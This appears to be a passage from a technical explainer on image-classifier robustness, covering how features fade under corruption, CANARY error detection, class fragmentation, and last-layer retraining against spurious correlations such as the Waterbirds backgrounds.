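The heads discussed so far receive one vector per image. A multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures, receives a separate vector for each patch, and this matters a great deal for repair. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 765 questions about real-world scenes. At their worst severity, the ImageNet-C corruptions lowered the three models' average accuracies by 8.1, 10.4 and 12.3 points.

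They then shifted and scaled each feature, as in batch normalisation, so that its mean and standard deviation matched those on clean images. A linear probe on the average of the patch vectors recovered most of what it had lost, but the models' own answers barely improved. The best version of the method recovered 9% to 15% of the loss.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an image has 196 patches, and corruption moves each patch's vector by a common shift of length 0.3 plus a random shift of length 1 that differs from patch to patch. The common shift makes up 0.09/1.09, or about 8%, of the squared shift in any one patch. Averaging the 196 patches leaves the common shift unchanged but reduces the squared random shift to 1/196, or about 0.005, so the common shift makes up about 95% of the squared shift in the average. Removing it therefore corrects almost all of the error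 in the average but very little of the error in each patch.

Piórczyński and colleagues found this pattern when they split the real shifts into a part common to all patches, a part tied to position in the image, a part tied to the whole image, and a remainder. The remainder was the largest part in every layer they examined. Contrast, defocus blur and fog responded best. These corruptions act smoothly over the whole picture, like the change of scale in the cat's-ear example. Results for JPEG compression, which damages small regions in different ways, got slightly worse.

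Piórczyński and colleagues also trained a small neural network to turn corrupted vectors into clean ones, using pairs of clean and corrupted vectors that no system in real use would have. It recovered at most a quarter of the loss, and only at a shallow layer, so early repair has a slight advantage for these models too. The network processed one patch at a time, and they conclude that the missing information has to come from the rest of the image.

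Finally, they replaced corrupted values with clean ones, the most direct of the tests described earlier. Moving every patch vector in a layer towards its clean value restored accuracy in proportion to the size of the move, so a perfect correction at one layer would have restored all the lost accuracy. Replacing the output of a single component usually recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy, and the best component to replace depended on the model.

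## What the head answers when features fade

A classifier's head always outputs a class, even when a picture is so damaged that its features contain almost no information about the object. The biases then determine which class scores highest, as they did in the first section's toy network when the cat's features faded.

The table extends that example, with features z = (2, 1), weights w_cat = (1, 0) and w_dog = (0, 1.5), and biases of 0 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". It multiplies both features by the same number, which shortens z without changing its direction.

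| Features multiplied by | Cat logit | Dog logit | Answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | cat | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | tie | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.05 | dog | 51% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.675 | dog | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | dog | 57% |

Below 0.6 the network labels the cat a dog. Its confidence falls to 50% and then rises again, so with no features left it is more confident in "dog" than it was in the correct answer on the clean picture. (The clean margin here is tiny. A real network usually gives a clear photograph much more than 55%.)

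### The best answer without a picture

The 57% has a simple interpretation. Suppose a network had to give every picture the same probability p of being a dog, and a share q of the training pictures show dogs. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. The best constant answer is therefore each class's share of the training set, so a bias gap of 0.3 is right for a training set with 57% dogs.

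Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) call this answer the optimal constant solution in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that a network's outputs tend to move towards it as the inputs become less like the training data, contrary to a common belief that outputs for unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary and overconfident.

The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Some changes to the inputs were artificial, such as the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C or blur on photographs of faces. Others were natural. For example, one network was trained on product photographs of furniture and tested on clip art of furniture, and another was trained on skin-lesion images from some countries and tested on images from others.

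The networks also used three training losses. Ordinary classifiers used cross-entropy. A second group trained with squared error to predict the reward for each answer. A third group predicted a continuous quantity, such as a person's age, as a mean and a spread, with a loss that penalised both a wrong mean and an unsuitable spread.

To measure how far a test set was from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a separate simple classifier to tell the two apart. The distance score is this classifier's average confidence that test inputs came from the test set. It is 0.5 when the sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. As the distance score went up, the original network's outputs moved closer to the constant answer, fairly consistently across datasets and loss functions.

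Networks that predict both an age and a spread gave wider spreads as the inputs became stranger. This is consistent with the best answer when there is no picture, which is the average age with a wide spread. It is also evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply produce smaller outputs, although that could account for an ordinary classifier's behavior.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the distance score. A test set containing only one familiar kind of training picture would score high because it would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, yet the network would probably classify it well. The evidence on transformers is also thin, because the only transformer in the main experiments read reviews, and all the image networks were convolutional.

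### How features fade on the way to the head

Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds biases. Kang and colleagues measured the average squared length of the product, before the biases, for rotated handwritten digits in a four-layer network and for noisy CIFAR-10 pictures in a ResNet-20. They divided each average by the corresponding average for ordinary test pictures. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trend on sketches and other artistic versions of the objects.

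The product can shrink even if the features do not. Suppose the toy network has a third feature, with a weight of zero for both classes, and a corruption changes the cat's features from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, 2). The squared length rises slightly, from 5 to 5.25, but the logits are again 1.0 and 1.05, and the answer is "dog". Only 1.25 of the 5.25, or 24%, comes from features with nonzero weights.

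Kang and colleagues found this effect in real networks. They measured what share of the features' squared length lay along the main directions that a layer's weight matrix responds to. That share fell as the inputs moved away from the training data, because training had matched the weights to the features of familiar pictures.

They also set the features near the end of a network to zero and computed the output from the remaining biases. The result was close to the optimal constant solution for an ordinary classifier and for a network that predicts rewards. So when features fade, the output moves toward this solution because the trained biases already encode it.

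Batch normalisation's stored statistics no longer fit corrupted pictures, but this mismatch can't be the only cause of the fading. Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, on digits and CIFAR-10, and found similar trends in all three. Updating the statistics may still restore some of the lost signal, as it did on ImageNet-C.

The mathematical analysis covers a simpler case, a deep network that separates two classes and has no bias terms except possibly one at the end. Training tends to give such a network weight matrices that respond to almost a single direction, so features outside that direction shrink with each layer. The theorem shows how easily this can happen, but the evidence that fog or noise pushes features outside that direction comes only from the experiments.

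### Declining to answer

If faded features lead to a known answer, an engineer can choose a training task for which that answer is a safe one. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward of each option and to take the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

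0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved towards these values, and the network abstained more and more often. On four datasets it earned about as much as an ordinary classifier on familiar pictures and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones.

The ordinary classifier never abstained because "abstain" was never a correct label in its training. A fairer comparison is a classifier that abstains whenever its answer's probability is too low. Naming a class with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Kang and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures themselves to correct the classifier's probabilities, then tested such a threshold as an upper bound on performance. They don't claim that predicting rewards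 beats the best existing methods.

Whether a confidence threshold catches faded features also depends on how common each class is in the training data. In a network trained on 1,000 equally common classes, the constant answer gives each class a probability of 0.1%, so confidence drops sharply as features fade. But if 99% of the training scans show healthy patients, the constant answer is "healthy" with 99% confidence, and a scan too blurred to interpret could pass any reasonable threshold.

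### Errors made with high confidence

On average, a classifier's confidence can match its accuracy quite well on damaged pictures. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tested the transformer ViT-B/16 on 1,000 blurred ImageNet photographs. The model classified 64.9% correctly, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.054. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures raised accuracy to 75.3% but barely changed the gap, which was 0.055.

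A user can't tell from a small average gap which answers are wrong. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied how well a score separates a network's correct answers from its errors. The standard score is the probability of the winning class. Like the gap between two logits, it responds to small shifts in only one direction at any point in feature space. ViT-B/16's features have 768 dimensions, so the score misses small shifts in the other 767 directions.

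Their method, CANARY, adds a second score computed from the features, without retraining the network:

1. Collect the features of all the training pictures that the network classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256.
2. Compute what is left of the new picture's features in the same way, and measure its distance to the 100th nearest training picture of the predicted class. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class.
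3. Convert this distance and the network's confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparison with correctly classified validation pictures. A low percentile is suspicious.
4. Combine them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on clean pictures only.

For example, with w = 0.8, a picture at the 60th percentile for confidence and the 1st for typicality scores −1.33. A picture at the 40th percentile for confidence and the 50th for typicality scores −0.87. CANARY therefore ranks the first picture as more likely to be an error, even though its confidence is higher.

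Shin and Kim remove the main directions because those mostly separate the classes, and the head has already used that information. Their measurements support this. With the feature score alone, comparing a picture only with its predicted class improved results by 5.6 points over comparing it with all classes. When they combined the feature score with confidence, the gain was about 0.2 points.

They compared CANARY with 19 other scores on 77 test sets: the 75 parts of ImageNet-C, a set of artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), and a set of unaltered photographs selected to be hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A). The table shows how often each score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error, averaged over these sets, where random guessing would give 50%.

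| Extractor | Confidence alone | Confidence and feature length | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 83.62 | 85.45 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31 | 85.15 | 85.76 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18 | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| DINOv2 | 85.19 | 85.50 | 85.38 |

The middle column shows that adding the feature vector's length to the confidence helped on DINOv2 but hurt on the other three networks, which suggests that a short vector is not a dependable sign of trouble. The confidence probably already includes any warning the length contains, since shorter features tend to bring the logits closer together.

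CANARY's gains are small, and almost zero on ViT-B/16. Its main advantage is that it rarely does harm. Across five extractors, it matched or beat plain confidence on 379 of 385 test sets, and its worst loss was 0.02 points. Other feature scores were much less reliable. On ViT-B/16, an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance scored 49.4%, and one version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features are from the class averages, scored 42.3%. Both were designed to detect unfamiliar pictures rather than errors, and a network can recognise the dog in an odd picture or misidentify the dog in an ordinary one.

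CANARY's gains were larger where confidence scores performed worse on clean pictures. Shin and Kim tested two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. CANARY gained 0.08 points on the version whose confidence scores performed better and 0.42 on the other. The version with the larger gain was also more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%, so accuracy alone doesn't indicate how far to trust a network's confidence.

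The type of change in the pictures affected the ranking far more than adding CANARY to the confidence did. For ViT-B/16, confidence ranked 85.8% of the pairs correctly under noise but only 68.4% on ImageNet-A. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, it ranked 55.4% correctly, hardly better than chance, and adding CANARY raised this to 55.6%. Some of this weakness may come from the way the photographs were selected. Still, a threshold that works under noise could fail to flag most of the errors on these photographs.

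CANARY can't detect every confident error, even in principle, a limit Shin and Kim state themselves. In the toy network, the features (1, 0.5, 2) would probably trigger it, because clean pictures leave the third feature near zero. But if a picture of a cat produces features that are typical of a dog, the distance to the nearest dogs is small, so nothing looks unusual.

### When a class breaks into fragments

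It therefore matters in practice whether corrupted cats end up among the dogs or in an empty region of feature space. Athreya and Rosen (2025) examined this in *HOLE* with a method from topology. They took last-layer features from a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using 200 pictures at a time, 20 from each class. They linked any two pictures whose features were closer than a threshold, so that each chain of linked pictures formed a group. As the threshold increased, the groups merged until all 200 pictures formed one.

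Global purity is the share of pictures that belong to the majority class of their group. Per-class purity is the largest share of a class's pictures that falls in a single group, averaged over the ten classes. The table gives both for clean pictures and for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

| Pictures | Accuracy (%) | Groups | Global purity | Per-class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
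| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 88.7 | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 75.2 | 83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 68.3 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 81.8 | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8 | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 80.0 | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption breaks each class into fragments and doesn't cause different classes to merge. The fragmentation is clear, and it grows as accuracy falls. If it occurs generally, it would help a method like CANARY, because many corrupted pictures would lie far from the usual features of every class.

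The evidence against merging is weaker. A group with one picture is always pure. With 128 groups for 200 pictures, the average group has fewer than two pictures, so global purity would be high even if the fragments of different classes were thoroughly mixed. Athreya and Rosen prove this property of purity in their appendix.

The choice of threshold may add to the effect. Their software picks thresholds using a score that weights global purity at 0.7 and per-class purity, for equally sized classes, at 0.3. Under the strongest noise, the fragmented grouping in the table scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.37, or about 0.78. A looser grouping with purities of, say, 0.7 and 0.6 would score only 0.67, so the software would choose many pure fragments over a few mixed groups.

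In another of their experiments, the classes did appear to merge. When they turned 10% of the pixels black or white at random, accuracy fell to 62.0%, and most classes joined a single large group at an early threshold. On the same kind of noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to exactly 10.0%. A network that gave every picture the same answer would also score 10.0%, because the ten classes were equally common, so the result is consistent with the network reverting to a constant answer.

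Athreya and Rosen's main measure of distance depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, so it doesn't change when a vector shrinks but keeps its direction, as the cat's does in the first table. Their fragments therefore show changes of direction, which can occur with or without fading.

The study of blurred photographs has the same limitation. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites features as a longer list with few active entries, to compare clean pictures with their corrupted copies. The angles between the clean and corrupted features had almost the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning had raised accuracy by about ten points. The paper suggests that the improvement may not depend on a fundamental change in the learned features. Fine-tuning could have changed the features' length, or how later layers and the head use them,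 without much effect on these angles. Training on blur gave almost no improvement on noise, and vice versa, so whatever changed was specific to the type of corruption.

### Features that grow under corruption

Fading can't serve as a warning when the features grow. Kang and colleagues report two such cases. One involves adversarial images, which were handwritten digits that they altered by computation to cause errors. These digits produced larger features than the originals in every layer, and outputs further from the constant answer. They suggest that the computation aligns the features more closely with the weights, the reverse of what happened with noise and rotation.

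The other case involves an ordinary corruption, impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture. In a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, blur made the features smaller, as expected, but impulse noise made them larger, and the estimated ages went up. Kang and colleagues think the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise produced strong but false evidence of wrinkles, which no measure of weak evidence would have detected.

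Blur may also affect the object and its surroundings differently. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, edited the backgrounds of pet photographs and measured how the edits changed a ResNet-18's output. The features that the head weights positively and those it weights negatively partly cancelled each other's response to the background. If their contributions are U₁ and U₂, the ratio

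(U₁ + U₂)² / (U₁² + U₂²)

is below 1 when they cancel. Blurring the photographs lowered the ratio from 0.906 to 0.619, so a larger share of the background's effect cancelled out. But the combined effect that remained still grew, from 0.00351 to 0.00559 on Shu's scale, while accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the blur result comes from one small network, so it needs replication. If it holds, a blurred animal could lose its influence on the answer while the lawn behind it gains some, and the logits would not have to shrink towards the biases.

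## Birds on the wrong background

A network can misidentify an object in an undamaged photograph if it relies on something that often appears with the object but isn't part of it. Most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most of those labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in X-rays from particular hospitals. The flowers and tokens are spurious features, like the lawn in the first section's toy network, while the butterfly's wings are a core feature.

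In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give these examples and argue that such networks often learn the core features well anyway. They attribute the error to the head, which gives the spurious features too much weight, so retraining the head alone should correct it.

### The Waterbirds images

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test set, half of each class appears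 on water and half on land.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

These counts come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training counts but assign them to the wrong groups, which would make landbirds on water the rarest. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.

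A network that classified images by background alone would get 95% of the training images right and every mismatched image wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups has the lowest. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

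Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained and for how long. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, it was 6.7%, so differences of ten or fifteen points between papers' baselines mean little. Some of the dataset's labels are also wrong, as Hill and colleagues note, so even a perfect classifier would score below 100%.

### Taking the background away

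Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s, pretrained on ImageNet, on different versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on the normal test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Normal backgrounds (%) | Grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4 | 94 |
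| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The standard network, in the first row, gained 20 points when the background was removed, although its weights had not changed. Its features must therefore describe the bird well enough for even the original head to identify it, as long as no forest or lake interferes. The same is true of the second network, which had never trained on a mismatched image.

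The network in the last row was trained on images without backgrounds, so it can't have learned to associate forests with landbirds. It still did almost as badly on normal images as the standard network, because it had never learned to ignore backgrounds. A low score on normal images therefore doesn't prove by itself that a network learned a spurious correlation. The third row is better evidence of one, because it shows that the same kind of network can cope with backgrounds when those in its training images don't predict the type of bird.

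Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% without them. The network seems to use whatever goes with the label, whether that is the bird or the background.

### Bird and background as separate scores

For each test image, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the logits for the full image with those for the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the bird and background logits was a good approximation of the full-image logits. The researchers call this logit additivity and conclude that the network computes the evidence from bird and background nearly independently and adds it in the last layer.

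Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that, within each class, a bird's appearance has nothing to do with the background behind it, which is roughly how Waterbirds works. Bayes' rule then splits the log-odds of "waterbird" over "landbird" into three terms:

log-odds = B + G + C

B is the logarithm of how much more common the bird's appearance is among waterbirds than among landbirds. G is the same quantity for the background. In the training set, G is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for water and about −2.9 for land. C reflects the class sizes and is ln(1,113/3,682), or about −1.2.

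Take a gull whose appearance is 20 times as common among waterbirds, so that B is 3.

| Picture | B | G | C | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on water | 3.0 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 4.7 | waterbird |
| Gull on land | 3.0 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −1.1 | landbird |
| Gull on grey | 3.0 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.8 | waterbird |

Even a network that had learned the training set's probabilities perfectly would classify this gull as a landbird in a forest, and as a waterbird once the forest was removed. The sum may also explain why waterbirds on land are misclassified most often. They need B to be above 4.1, while landbirds on water only need it to be below −1.7.

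If the four groups were equally common, G and C would both be zero and the gull on land would score 3.0. So using the background would not help a head trained on balanced images.

### Replacing the head

Kirichenko and colleagues call their repair deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze the extractor and discard the head.
2. Take images that the extractor has not trained on, with labels for both bird and background. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
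3. Compute their features, rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fit a new linear head. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty) sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random samples and average the ten heads.

The penalty matters because a head with 2,048 features and only 500 images can easily find accidental patterns. The new head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% with the penalty, but reached only 87.7% without it. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to reduce the error on whichever group is worst. It reached 91.4%, but it needs a background label for every training image.

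*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reproduced the result and reported each group separately.

| Group | Original head (%) | New head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |

Accuracy rose on both mismatched groups and fell slightly on both matched groups. Because most training images are matched, the average weighted by training frequencies fell from 98.1% to 94.2% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

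Retraining more of the network didn't help. When they reset and retrained the last block as well, worst-group accuracy was 90.7%, and when they reset every layer, it was 35.6%. The 35.6% is mostly because 500 images are too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. A fairer comparison is the run that started from ImageNet weights and trained every layer on the balanced images, which reached 89.3%. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' surgical fine-tuning results.

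### Is it the new head or the balanced data?

LaBonte and colleagues had earlier reported that retraining the head helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch" because it seemed to require no information about groups. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, set out to explain this result.

They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average. The largest group would dominate that average, so the original head would suit only that group. The features of held-out images wouldn't have collapsed, so a head trained on them might do better. But on two image datasets and two text datasets, their measure of collapse never approached zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

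They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total number of images fixed. For a fair comparison, the networks that kept their original heads also trained on the held-out images. Retraining the head clearly helped only when the held-out images were better balanced than the training images, and it did harm when they were less balanced.

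Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier study's gain from retraining on Waterbirds to its held-out images, which came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced within each class. When the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, and with no other correction, retraining gave no reliable gain on any of the four datasets.

This rules out the idea that a fresh head is better in itself, but it leaves Kirichenko and colleagues' main claim standing, because their method always used balanced images. It even lends the claim some support. Hill and colleagues found that a head retrained at a given ratio reached about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. If the extractor had failed to learn the birds, a new head could hardly have kept up with a network free to learn them again. (The match was close on Waterbirds and much looser on the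 CelebA portraits.)

### Where the good features come from

Most of the networks so far had trained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this contributed.

| Extractor's training | Waterbirds, original head (%) | Waterbirds, new head (%) | CelebA, original head (%) | CelebA, new head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
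| The dataset only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

Without ImageNet pretraining, the features learned from Waterbirds were poor, and the best head the method could find classified barely half of the worst group correctly. Features learned from ImageNet alone reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, so most of what the new head needed was there before any training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also removed all the mismatched images from the extractor's training data and still reached 89.9% with a new head, but that is only 1.2 points higher than with ImageNet features alone.

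CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds that a network can learn core features from biased data. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images compared with 4,795 in Waterbirds, an extractor trained from scratch did almost as well as one pretrained on ImageNet.

To find out when this kind of learning fails, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

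When the two halves agreed in every training picture, the networks used only the top digit, so their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head trained on balanced pictures did well on the digits and the clothes, but a control experiment makes the clothes result doubtful evidence of good features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, then gave them new heads for the bottom half. These heads reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, although the extractors had not needed any of those objects in training. With perfect agreement, the original networks clearly beat this control only on digits, where they reached 99%. When the halves disagreed in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the original networks beat the control on all three.

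A theoretical account by Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), *Freeze then Train*, fits this pattern. They find that a network learns core features well only when those features predict the label with less noise than the spurious ones do. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label 5% of the time and the bird almost never does, so the condition holds. When the top digit always agrees with the label, the bottom half cannot be less noisy, so the condition fails. *Complexity Matters*, by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), adds that networks learn core features more slowly when the spurious features are simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Hill and colleagues call such work promising but say that the basic assumption, that ordinary training learns both kinds of feature, still lacks a substantial theoretical justification.

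The noise condition could easily fail in medicine, where a diagnosis may be hard to read from an image while some marker from the clinic correlates almost perfectly with it.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Le and colleagues tried deep feature reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant cases do. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto some of the malignant validation and test images.

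| Group | Original head (%) | New head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The worst group gained 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch lost almost 17, so average accuracy over the two patch-free groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The new head mainly predicts "malignant" more often. One likely reason, largely unrelated to patches, is the change in class balance. About 88% of the training images were benign, which corresponds to a C of about 2.0 in favour of "benign", and a balanced held-out set removes this bias.

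The original head may not have relied on the patch for malignant lesions. If it did, pasting a patch onto a malignant image should have made "benign" more likely, but accuracy was about the same with and without one. After retraining, images with a patch became easier to classify than images without one in both classes. This may be an artefact, because all the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real. A head that could tell pasted patches from real ones would have a new shortcut.

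Le and colleagues mapped where in the picture each feature responded. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch or the image border. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The new head gave some of these mixed features large weights, so it still partly relied on the patch.

A linear head can still recover the lesion when features mix it with the patch. If one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures only the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. This is harder here because a feature that switches to the patch carries no information about the lesion whenever a patch is present. The L1 penalty also discourages such combinations because it keeps few features. On the skin images, about 96% of the new head's weights were zero, compared with 65% on Waterbirds.

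The retraining set had at most 240 images, so the shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing result. Le and colleagues accept that either the features or the way of fitting the head could be at fault. They also caution that such response maps may be inaccurate, and their examples of mixed features don't show how common those features are.

### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

Pasted birds and patches are artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They froze its extractor and gave it heads for ImageNet-9, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. A head trained on ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background, but 86% on backgrounds from other pictures chosen at random.

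They then trained a head on pictures with such random backgrounds, and it did better on random backgrounds, black backgrounds and paintings. On test images where object and background disagreed, the share of answers that matched the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. The head therefore accounts for some of the reliance on backgrounds, but about three quarters of these errors remained with the new head. A head trained on both random and ordinary backgrounds kept nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

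Texture can also mislead a network. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet usually name the texture, while people usually name the shape. Shape bias is the share of such decisions that follow the shape. To raise it, researchers train on Stylized ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs repainted so that their textures no longer indicate the class. The table compares training a new head on these pictures with training a whole ResNet-50.

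| What trained on which pictures | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| New head, ordinary and stylised | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |
| New head, stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Whole network, ordinary and stylised | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| Whole network, stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |

On ImageNet-C, the best new head gained 0.9 points, while training the whole network on the same mixture gained 5.9. With stylised pictures alone, a new head raised shape bias by 12.6 points and a new network raised it by 60. So the frozen features contain some information about shape that the original head did not use, but a network can learn far more of it if the extractor is trained too. The ImageNet-C result agrees with the earlier evidence that, for corruptions, repairing the extractor helps much more than repairing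 the head.

(The transformer ViT-B/16 gained slightly more from a new head, going from 49.7% to 52.0% on ImageNet-C. All the networks in these experiments use designs from 2021 or earlier, so the numbers may not carry over to extractors like DINOv3.)

### Finding spurious features nobody has listed

Deep feature reweighting requires someone to identify and label the spurious feature. This is trivial for Waterbirds, but nobody has a complete list of the spurious features that accompany ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

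In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for spurious features. They used a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, because people find its features easier to interpret. For a given class and feature, human annotators viewed the few images that activated the feature most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature belonged to the object. The same highlighting then provided masks for many more images without further human work. Using these masks, Singla and Feizi found that several popular ImageNet models rely heavily on spurious features, so the problem isn't limited to datasets that researchers built to show it.

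*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Barlow, a tool for analysing a network's errors. Barlow takes features from a robust network and searches for those whose presence or absence goes with a high error rate in the network under study. For example, it might find that most errors on tench occur when the feature for a fisherman's hands is weak. An engineer could then collect pictures of tench without fishermen and use them to retrain the head.

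Barlow finds associations, and the features it reports come from a different network, so the network under study may not use hands at all. Pictures without hands may simply be darker or show smaller fish. Editing the hands out of a picture, or retraining the head on a balanced set of pictures, would test the explanation.

### What counts as a sound feature

Calling the features sound and the weights faulty means that some linear head could have used the same features to do well on every group. A linear probe's success is stronger evidence about the features than its failure is, and 240 skin images may be too few to find a good head even if one exists.

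The claim also holds only for a particular extractor and task. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had sound features for Waterbirds, but one without that training had poor features. The frozen features allowed a partial repair for backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and very little repair for corrupted photographs.

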